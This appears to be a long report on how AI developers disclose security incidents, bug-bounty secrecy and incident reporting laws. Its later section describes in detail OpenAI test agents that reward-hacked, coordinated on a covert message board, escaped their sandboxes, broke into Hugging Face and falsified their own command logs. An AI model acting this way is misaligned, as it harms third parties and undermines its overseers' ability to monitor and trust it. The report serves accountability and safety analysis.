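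In October another security company, Cathedral, reached Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through flaws in other companies' business software. Its AI agents took less than 12 hours to get to salaries, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models. The Washington Post first reported the breach on 26 October, using Cathedral's own report. Anthropic said it had noticed some of the activity through its monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and had cut off access the same day (TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*). Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic also disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

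Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral sells security services, so an alarming report is good advertising. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post and thought Anthropic could have done much better.

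Both security companies were directing their own AI tools. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had escaped its control when they broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as Fortune (2026) reported in July.

### How the answers vary by type

The table covers the cases where the developer made a public statement. Each row shows who spoke first and how the developer answered the last five of the six questions.

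| Case | First to speak | Technical cause | Detection | Own mistakes | Who was affected | What will change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: caching bug | Probably users | Full explanation | Not stated | A server change, not described | 1.2% of a group of unknown size | Checks and better logs, mostly in place |
| Exposure: Claude Code | A researcher | Packaging error | Not stated | A manual release step | No customers, it said | More automation |
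| Supplier: Mixpanel | Mixpanel and OpenAI | Not stated by OpenAI | By Mixpanel, method not stated | None | Types of user, no number | Mixpanel dropped, stricter rules for suppliers |
| Supplier: Axios library | OpenAI, about its own exposure | Full explanation | Not stated | Two wrong settings | Users of its Mac apps | New certificate, corrected settings |
| Intrusion: Mythos | Bloomberg | Under investigation | Not stated | None | Not stated | Not stated |
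| Intrusion: OpenAI's code | Hacktron | Only implied by the repair | Hacktron's report | None | Not stated | Narrower permissions |
| Intrusion: Anthropic's business systems | The Washington Post | Flaws in suppliers' software | Partly its own monitoring | None | Some customers and partners, no number | Suppliers' flaws fixed |

AI developers have mostly followed the cloud companies' pattern. OpenAI gave its fullest explanations when its own software or settings had failed and customers had either noticed the problem or needed to act. In the three intrusions in the table, an outsider spoke first and the developer admitted no specific mistake. The 2023 forum intrusion also fits this pattern.

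But three of these four intruders had reasons to talk about what they had done. Hacktron and Cathedral wanted credit for their work, and the Mythos group gave Bloomberg a demonstration. Spies and most thieves would rather go unnoticed, so the known cases are probably weak evidence of how developers handle serious theft.

### When the loss is research or a model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A developer can cut off someone who only has access to a model through its servers by closing their account, but someone with a copy of the weights could run the model on other computers, where the developer can't monitor or stop them.

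According to accounts of the intrusions at OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in October 2026, neither company lost any model weights. Infobae infers that AI companies guard their models far better than their office software. This is plausible, but it is based on intrusions that became public, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. Research secrets are even harder to track, because a useful idea can fit in a chat message or a conversation. Infobae reports that in October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a television in the executives' meeting room.

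Breach laws might not require a company that lost only weights or research to notify the public. If OpenAI's executives applied their 2023 reasoning again, they might keep quiet about the theft of an entire model, provided the thief took no customer data and didn't seem to work for a foreign government.

The SEC's rule on material incidents could cover such a theft, and it may soon apply to Anthropic. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* reports that the company filed to go public hours before the Cathedral story appeared.

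## Jailbreak bounties and confidential reports to regulators

Hacktron was free to publish a detailed account of how it got into OpenAI's code, but researchers whom OpenAI pays to get past its models' safeguards have to sign an agreement to keep the details secret. Anthropic has a similar rule for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its developer has trained or set it to refuse. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report serious failures to officials, who mostly keep the reports confidential.

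### What the jailbreak bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to people who find flaws in a company's products and report them privately. Anthropic runs one for jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties for others. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of requests. The jailbreak has to defeat Anthropic's classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It also has to produce detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions, which Anthropic shows only to people it has accepted into the program. The top reward was $15,000 in an earlier round and $25,000 in the round described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

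Researchers must apply, and those accepted get free access to a model with the same safeguards that customers have. They also sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed. They also may not describe the classifiers or name other participants. Anthropic may publish anything they submit, at any time, but doesn't promise to publish any of it.

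OpenAI's terms are much the same. In July 2026 OpenAI turned a temporary bounty for biological jailbreaks into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the temporary round, the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026).

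In March, OpenAI (2026) also announced a public bounty for other AI faults. It covers attacks in which an attacker's text takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which go to the private programmes. For faults outside its listed categories, OpenAI will consider paying only if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so the bounty is mainly for faults that OpenAI can repair.

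| Programme | What it pays for | Who may join | What a participant may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Accepted applicants | That the programme exists and that they take part |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Accepted applicants | No prompts, answers or findings, under the April terms |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents and other abuse, but not jailbreaks | The public | Details, once OpenAI authorises it |
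| Anthropic, software | Flaws in its code and infrastructure | Researchers who follow its rules | Details, once Anthropic confirms in writing |
| OpenAI, software | Flaws in its code and infrastructure | Researchers who follow its rules | Details, once OpenAI authorises it |

### How software bounties differ

With ordinary software, secrecy usually ends once the vendor has fixed the flaw and published an advisory. Even when customers have no patch to install, the researcher can explain the flaw afterwards, as Mollema did with Entra ID.

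Both AI developers follow this custom for their own software. Anthropic says in its May 2026 policy that it fully supports "researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities" and asks researchers to agree the timing with the company. OpenAI aims to authorise disclosure within 90 days of receiving a report. It pays up to $100,000 for a software flaw, according to DIGIT, twice what it pays for a universal biological jailbreak.

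The policies differ most on whether researchers may warn other companies. Anthropic's software policy lets researchers report similar flaws to other organisations, and the company promises never to restrict this. Its jailbreak agreement has no such exception, so a participant who found that the same jailbreak worked on a competitor's model would apparently need Anthropic's permission before warning the competitor.

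These agreements bind only the people who sign them. Anyone else who finds a jailbreak can post it online, though doing so may break the developer's terms of service. Anthropic hopes its bounty will also become the main legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public.

### The case for keeping jailbreaks secret

The best argument for secrecy is that a jailbreak may never be completely fixed. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". OpenAI similarly excludes jailbreaks from its software policy because they aren't separate bugs that engineers can fix directly.

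In June 2026, Anthropic partly fixed a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, a new model. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and it might also notice repeated attempts.

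Publishing a jailbreak also brings fewer immediate benefits than publishing a software flaw. Harbourline's customers can install version 4.7 of its program after reading an advisory. Users of a hosted AI model can't install a better classifier, so only the developer can protect them. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so a developer that publishes one after fixing its own model could expose the others. If a published jailbreak reveals how to make a biological weapon, nobody can withdraw the information.

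Anthropic has included some of this reasoning in a draft scale that rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. On the last measure, a public technique gets the maximum score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Anthropic can also raise the overall rating if no fix is likely soon.

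This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but the scale counts the help publication gives attackers and leaves out any help it gives other developers. In the same document, Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic doesn't say whether this might also apply to jailbreaks once the developer has done what it can.

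### The case for telling more people

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that the reporting of AI flaws lags far behind reporting in software security, and makes three proposals. Researchers would use a standard form and agreed rules of conduct, which would make a flaw easier to reproduce and its urgency easier to judge. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and legally protect researchers who act in good faith. New shared infrastructure would pass each report on to everyone the flaw might affect.

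Legal protection matters because looking for jailbreaks often means breaking the terms of service. The private bounties protect researchers the developer has chosen, but those researchers give up the right to publish. OpenAI's software policy promises legal protection for model safety research that follows the policy, even though it excludes jailbreaks from rewards. Someone who studies a kind of harm that neither company pays for therefore has some protection at OpenAI, but still needs the company to take the report seriously.

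Defenders of secrecy cite the fact that jailbreaks can work on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues use the same fact to argue against keeping reports inside one company, because if one developer's flaw is probably also its competitors' flaw, the competitors' users are left exposed. This is a persuasive reason to tell other developers, which doesn't require publishing the jailbreak, but a weaker reason to tell everyone. The proposals also borrow from software security, where most flaws can be fixed, an advantage AI developers lack.

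The Fable 5 episode shows what can happen when nobody has agreed how to judge a report. The US government learned of the Amazon researchers' findings and put export controls on Fable 5 and a related model on 12 June, three days after their release. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Anthropic reports that several weaker models, including ones from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities, though it did the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If that is right, the alarm was out of proportion to the danger, and a shared procedure for judging reports might have shown this within days.

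Anthropic is now developing its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and let officials test the new safeguards. This is fairly close to the shared reporting that Longpre and colleagues want, but so far the recipients are large companies and one government, so independent researchers and small developers might not receive any reports.

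Developers could also publish more without giving attackers instructions. They could report how many universal jailbreaks their bounties found, how serious each was, how long the repair took and how well it worked. Anthropic's post about Fable 5 gives dates, a success rate for the new classifier and the side effects on ordinary users without revealing the technique. But Anthropic wrote that post after a government order took its product offline, and neither company promises in its bounty terms to publish a similar account of an ordinary submission.

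### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first state law in the US to make developers of the most powerful models report "critical safety incidents". The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. It lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this results in death or injury.
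- A catastrophic risk, such as a model's expert help with a biological weapon, materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. If Harbourline trained a model this powerful and a thief copied its weights, it would have nothing to report under the first category unless somebody died or was injured as a result, and by then a warning would be much less useful.

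A developer must report an incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, which Cal OES describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

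The reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. These items clearly cover only one of the six questions, the one about events. A developer could comply without disclosing the technical cause, its mistakes or its planned repairs.

The public can't obtain these reports, because the law exempts them from California's public-records act. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. Johnson (2025), a reporter at the news site CalMatters, points out that the public therefore won't learn which models were involved. So few companies train models of this size that anonymity may be hard to preserve. If only one incident occurs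 in a year, readers may guess whose it was, so officials might describe it even more vaguely.

### What New York and the EU require

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, it and an Illinois law, SB 315, also require reports of "critical safety incidents". When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report after determining that an incident had occurred, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee developers and issue yearly reports. New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but as under the SEC's rule, it runs from the company's own determination, which leaves the company some control over the date.

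Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required some AI developers to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The requirement covers developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

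The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers that sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Such breaches include the copying of model weights, so Harbourline might have to report its theft to the EU within five days, even though it wouldn't have to report it to California. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

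The code also asks for far more detail than California does. Reports should describe the chain of events, the harm, what the developer has done or will do about it, and a root-cause analysis that includes any safeguards that failed. Developers should update the report at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, then send a final version within 60 days. Such a report would contain most of what belongs in a good postmortem, but it goes to the AI Office, which must protect confidential information, and neither the Act nor the code requires a public version.

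| | California | New York | EU, with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Injury linked to weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | "Critical safety incidents", as the state defines them | Death, serious harm, disrupted infrastructure or violated rights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office, sometimes national authorities |
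| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | A yearly report | No regular publication |

### Whether confidential reports replace public ones

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have announced filing an incident report under any of these laws, and California's first summary isn't due until 2027. There may have been no incident serious enough to report, or developers may have filed reports that only the government can see. State lawmakers called it "unclear" whether AI companies were following state law, according to Mission Local.

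The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an OpenAI test, is the best-known candidate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside California's rules. LawAI says it is "far from clear" whether the rules applied. Nobody is known to have been injured, so the deception category seems the most relevant. Lawyers could argue over whether the test was designed to provoke that behaviour, since KQED says the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. They could also argue over whether the incident showed a higher risk of a catastrophe.

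OpenAI published its findings even though it had no clear duty to do so. It then asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. OpenAI had opposed that bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Wider monitoring would help companies find such incidents, but they wouldn't necessarily explain them any better to the public unless the law also required publication.

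Requirements to report confidentially to regulators could displace public reports, as breach laws may have done. A company could announce that it had informed the authorities and say nothing more. Something similar happened with Grok's sexualised images, when Ofcom received more information than the public did. But there is no way to know whether X and xAI would have told the public more if Ofcom hadn't asked.

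Reporting duties could also make public accounts more likely. A developer that has to send EU regulators a root-cause analysis has already done the most laborious part of a postmortem, much like a cloud company that owes its customers a confidential one. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If government officials already held a company's detailed confidential report, the company would be taking a risk by publishing a more favorable account, though it could avoid that risk by publishing nothing.

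Lawsuits may influence the choice between public and confidential reports more than the reporting laws do. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public" by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a claim under a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had publicly called the attack a "warning shot" and listed safeguards it was strengthening, and the state's lawyers can now quote those statements. Another developer might conclude that a confidential report is safer than a public one. But that protection is limited, because SB 53 lets the attorney general pass incident reports to other parts of the government, and an exemption from public-records requests doesn't by itself stop a plaintiff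 from demanding the facts in discovery.

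## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

The attack that led California to sue OpenAI began during a routine test. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability by running them as agents, which work through a task and issue commands on their own. Hundreds of these agents got out of their test environment and took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had misbehaved, as Grok had, but this time a victim also had credentials stolen. OpenAI could have reported the event as a breach in a short notice, or as a failure of its own systems in a postmortem.

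### The victim's disclosure

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion, on 16 July, three days after it ended and before the company knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploaded data. The intruder then collected credentials and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. By the time of the disclosure, Hugging Face had fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and reported the break-in to law enforcement, but it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens.

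Hugging Face included much more in its breach notice than most companies do. It gave the technical cause and explained that an AI system for sorting security alerts had detected the attack. It wrote less about its own mistakes, but it promised that serious alerts would now reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend alerts had been slower.

Hugging Face could tell from more than 17,000 recorded events that the intruder was an AI system, but not which one. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or a freely available one without restrictions, and both guesses were wrong. Safeguards in commercial models blocked its investigators from analysing records of the attack, so they ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on the company's own computers.

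On 27 July Hugging Face published a technical timeline that Willison (2026) called "extremely detailed" in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. The company released it "because the technique matters more than the incident", according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. A check on customers' data found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests, according to a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

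Hugging Face later softened its wording about whether those datasets held the answers to OpenAI's test. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach doesn't count such changes as failures, because a dated correction shows what a company knew and when. Microsoft, by contrast, left its unproven crash-dump theory uncorrected for months.

### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of internal credentials by agents taking a test called ExploitGym. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. OpenAI realised from this reply that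 both companies were investigating the same attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day. It wrote that its models, running with reduced safeguards, had used an unknown flaw in internal software to reach the internet and had then broken into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. It gave few dates and credited its own security team with discovering the activity. The notice also described how OpenAI's models could help defenders and invited defenders to apply for access.

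Security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*. The invitation makes that criticism understandable. But when OpenAI found the link, it told Hugging Face the same day and publicly took responsibility the next day.

Pressure for a fuller account grew quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions at a press event on 23 July, saying the company was still investigating. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had said he strongly believed that OpenAI meant no harm (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). On 25 July he nevertheless asked for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing to build defences (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’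 in wake of OpenAI attack*).

OpenAI added dated updates to its notice on 28 and 29 July. It said the "pre-release" model mentioned in its first announcement was a research prototype it had never planned to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. JFrog, whose software contained the flaw, responded in the usual way, with release notes that listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

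### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, 37 days after it made the connection. Its account begins well before July and gives the times of many events to the minute.

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The sandboxes used in the hacking tests had no direct internet access, and the agents in them were supposed to work separately. They could install software only through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI hosted. During training in May, agents that were missing files they needed began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory. They also found ways to reach the internet through Artifactory.

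OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | No response described |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network, which responders linked to the message board | Advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Signs that an intruder had taken control of Artifactory, which had failed the night before | Took it offline, rebuilt it, and resumed testing on 7 July |
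| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Stopped the tests and investigated |

Agents regained internet access within minutes of midnight on 8 July. Over the weekend of 11 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and copied four private collections of code. They went from access to a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

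OpenAI admits that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders who handled the July outage weren't aware of the message board or its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI doesn't say why the on-call staff thought the June test could continue. It is still reviewing how it responds to this kind of incident.

The report is more thorough about why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI mainly blames "reward hacking", getting a high score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a hidden program. It found a way to open the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as that training run went on.

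The test, ExploitGym, made the problem worse. It asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw, and some of its tasks may be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent, and agents that worked longer were more likely to end up on the board.

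OpenAI's plan covers security, monitoring, training and incident response. Many items are still in development and have no deadline. The most specific is a system that reads the models' reasoning during training and testing and is meant to notify staff of trouble within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This rule addresses the failure on 27 June, when people received an alert but let the test continue. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it designed the system after the attack, and no one outside the company has confirmed this.

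### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI also allowed an investigation by outsiders, who published their findings under their own names on the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

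The investigators received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, including their reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had divided the work among themselves, and one with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents volunteered to ruin their own chances of passing the test if that would produce useful information for the others.

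Most of this effort was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how the agents got their answers. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents using the board had worked out how to generate the test's correct answers within about four hours. They could have submitted those answers, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each one. They spent days looking for ways to fool it, and broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked.

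OpenAI set the dates METR would examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two agreed on seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour and reasoning. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs, as well as the training in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims.

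OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report. It allowed only 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. The investigators also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some editing judgements, but they stand by their conclusions.

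OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. The first visit was meant to last two days, and on the first two visits they had about 285 records that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 records, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some readers thought OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation, which seems a little harsh given the added access. But OpenAI could have refused to provide that access, and the subjects it kept out of scope include its own mistakes, on which a company most needs outside scrutiny.

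### Where the reports differ

| Question | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI, 26 August | METR and Redwood, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | A weekend intrusion, few dates | Sequence of events, few dates | Events since April, many to the minute | 7 to 13 July in detail |
| Technical cause? | Two flaws in its own software, attacker unknown | A flaw in internal software, reduced safeguards | Several flaws, training that rewarded cheating, impossible tasks | Impossible tasks and a shared message board |
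| How did anyone detect it? | AI-assisted monitoring | Its security team, no date or method | An alert on 19 July, after earlier warnings | Out of scope |
| The organisation's mistakes? | Implied by the repairs | Containment needed strengthening | Missed warnings, partly explained | Out of scope |
| Who was affected? | Internal data and credentials, customers under review | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, users of two other services, OpenAI itself | Out of scope |
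| What will change? | Flaws closed, faster alerts | Stricter controls, no dates | A long plan, few dates | Out of scope |

The August reports emphasize different motives. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents looked for solutions online, while METR found that learning about the scorer mattered more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, mentions both. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding a test's answers more carefully wouldn't stop agents that had already worked them out.

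OpenAI and METR also seem to disagree about falsified records. The agents had developed a way to make a record show one command when a different one had run. METR found this in at least 96 of its records, about 7%. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate such records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Neither report explains the discrepancy. OpenAI and METR may mean different logs, and all the cases METR found were small, obvious tests.

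OpenAI calls the attack "an outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of events. Its own evidence casts some doubt on this, because agents had been using improvised message boards since May and similar behaviour had become more serious during training. METR was not allowed to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI also withheld the name of "Organization 1", a service where the agents had used a customer's account to store files. This omission matters little, because OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the service beyond that account. The missing details of how OpenAI trained the main model matter more, because researchers would need them to work out whether other models are likely to behave the same way.

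### Reasoning as evidence

After an ordinary outage, investigators have to ask engineers why their actions seemed safe. In this case, much of the reasoning was already written down, because models like these work through a problem in text before acting, and OpenAI keeps that text, called a "chain of thought".

These records show that the agents had some information about the limits of their task. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In another record, an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized", then added "Yet goal solution". Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, judged from the actions he could see that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His description and the records could both be accurate, but only OpenAI could supply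 the agents' reasoning.

But a chain of thought, the text a model generates on the way to an answer, may leave out whatever determined that answer. Developers could also make it unreliable as evidence. Pilots in New Zealand disabled their cockpit recorders after prosecutors used one against a crew. A developer that penalised a model for writing about cheating might similarly teach it to cheat without writing about it. METR says OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' chains of thought, which is a good reason to take them seriously as evidence.

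The three investigators also had too much text to read themselves. An equal share for each was about 72 records a day, and many records were millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time. One of its summaries described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project but didn't make clear that the attempt was deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had lied but couldn't rule it out.

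OpenAI's two reports therefore explain more about why an agent posted a message than about why a person let the June test continue. Some of the staff's reasons may be in chat messages or notes. OpenAI could have published those reasons without naming anyone, as Etsy and GitLab do.

### Blamelessness when the actor is a model

Blameless postmortems assume that the people involved acted in good faith, which is hard to apply to a model. The method protects employees' careers so that they will speak freely, a reason that doesn't apply to an agent, and "good faith" is an odd description of software that falsified its own records. A company can still use the practical part of the method, which is to ask what made the behaviour likely and change that.

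OpenAI mostly explains the conditions behind its agents' cheating. It describes the training that rewarded cheating, the impossible tasks, the login that many agents shared and the missing safeguards. xAI, by contrast, blamed an unauthorised change for Grok's behaviour without explaining what had allowed it.

Focusing on the model still carries a risk, because an account in which agents do nearly everything can seem complete even if it mentions few human decisions. OpenAI's summary accurately refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed", but people chose to turn off the safeguards, gave the agents a shared route out of their sandboxes and restarted the tests on 7 July. Hugging Face's flaws were also part of the cause, although as the victim it was less responsible.

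People at OpenAI may need protection from blame as much as engineers elsewhere do. The employee who advised against stopping the test in June had probably never seen agents cooperate this way. If OpenAI punished that employee, the next person on call might stop tests more readily, but colleagues might also write less in the incident log.

### Publishing under legal threat

OpenAI had strong legal reasons to say little. Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging the company under the main US law against hacking. He compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that also escaped, and suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Hutchins pointed out that the law generally applies only to those who hack a system knowingly, which may not describe a company whose agents chose the target.

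Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the August report, and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach. CrowdStrike and other experts investigated for OpenAI's outside counsel, an arrangement that lawyers recommend and that may have kept the experts' reports confidential. OpenAI then published its own account of the facts, as Cloudflare had done after intruders breached its systems in 2023.

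This is the second case, after CrowdStrike's outage, in which a company published a long report while facing legal action. Fear of lawsuits may have affected the contents, and could explain why the report has so little about human decisions. But it didn't stop OpenAI from publishing. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, knew whose agents were responsible and was publishing its own timeline. OpenAI also wanted customers and governments to trust it with stronger models. California's lawsuit in November may make the next company more cautious.

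### Other companies and other incidents

Most of the year's other known incidents have produced shorter accounts, and in several cases the public waited longer.

| Incident | When it happened | When it was disclosed | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July, and by OpenAI on 21 July | The victim |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
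| Google | May | September | The press |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | 10 September, to the government | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |

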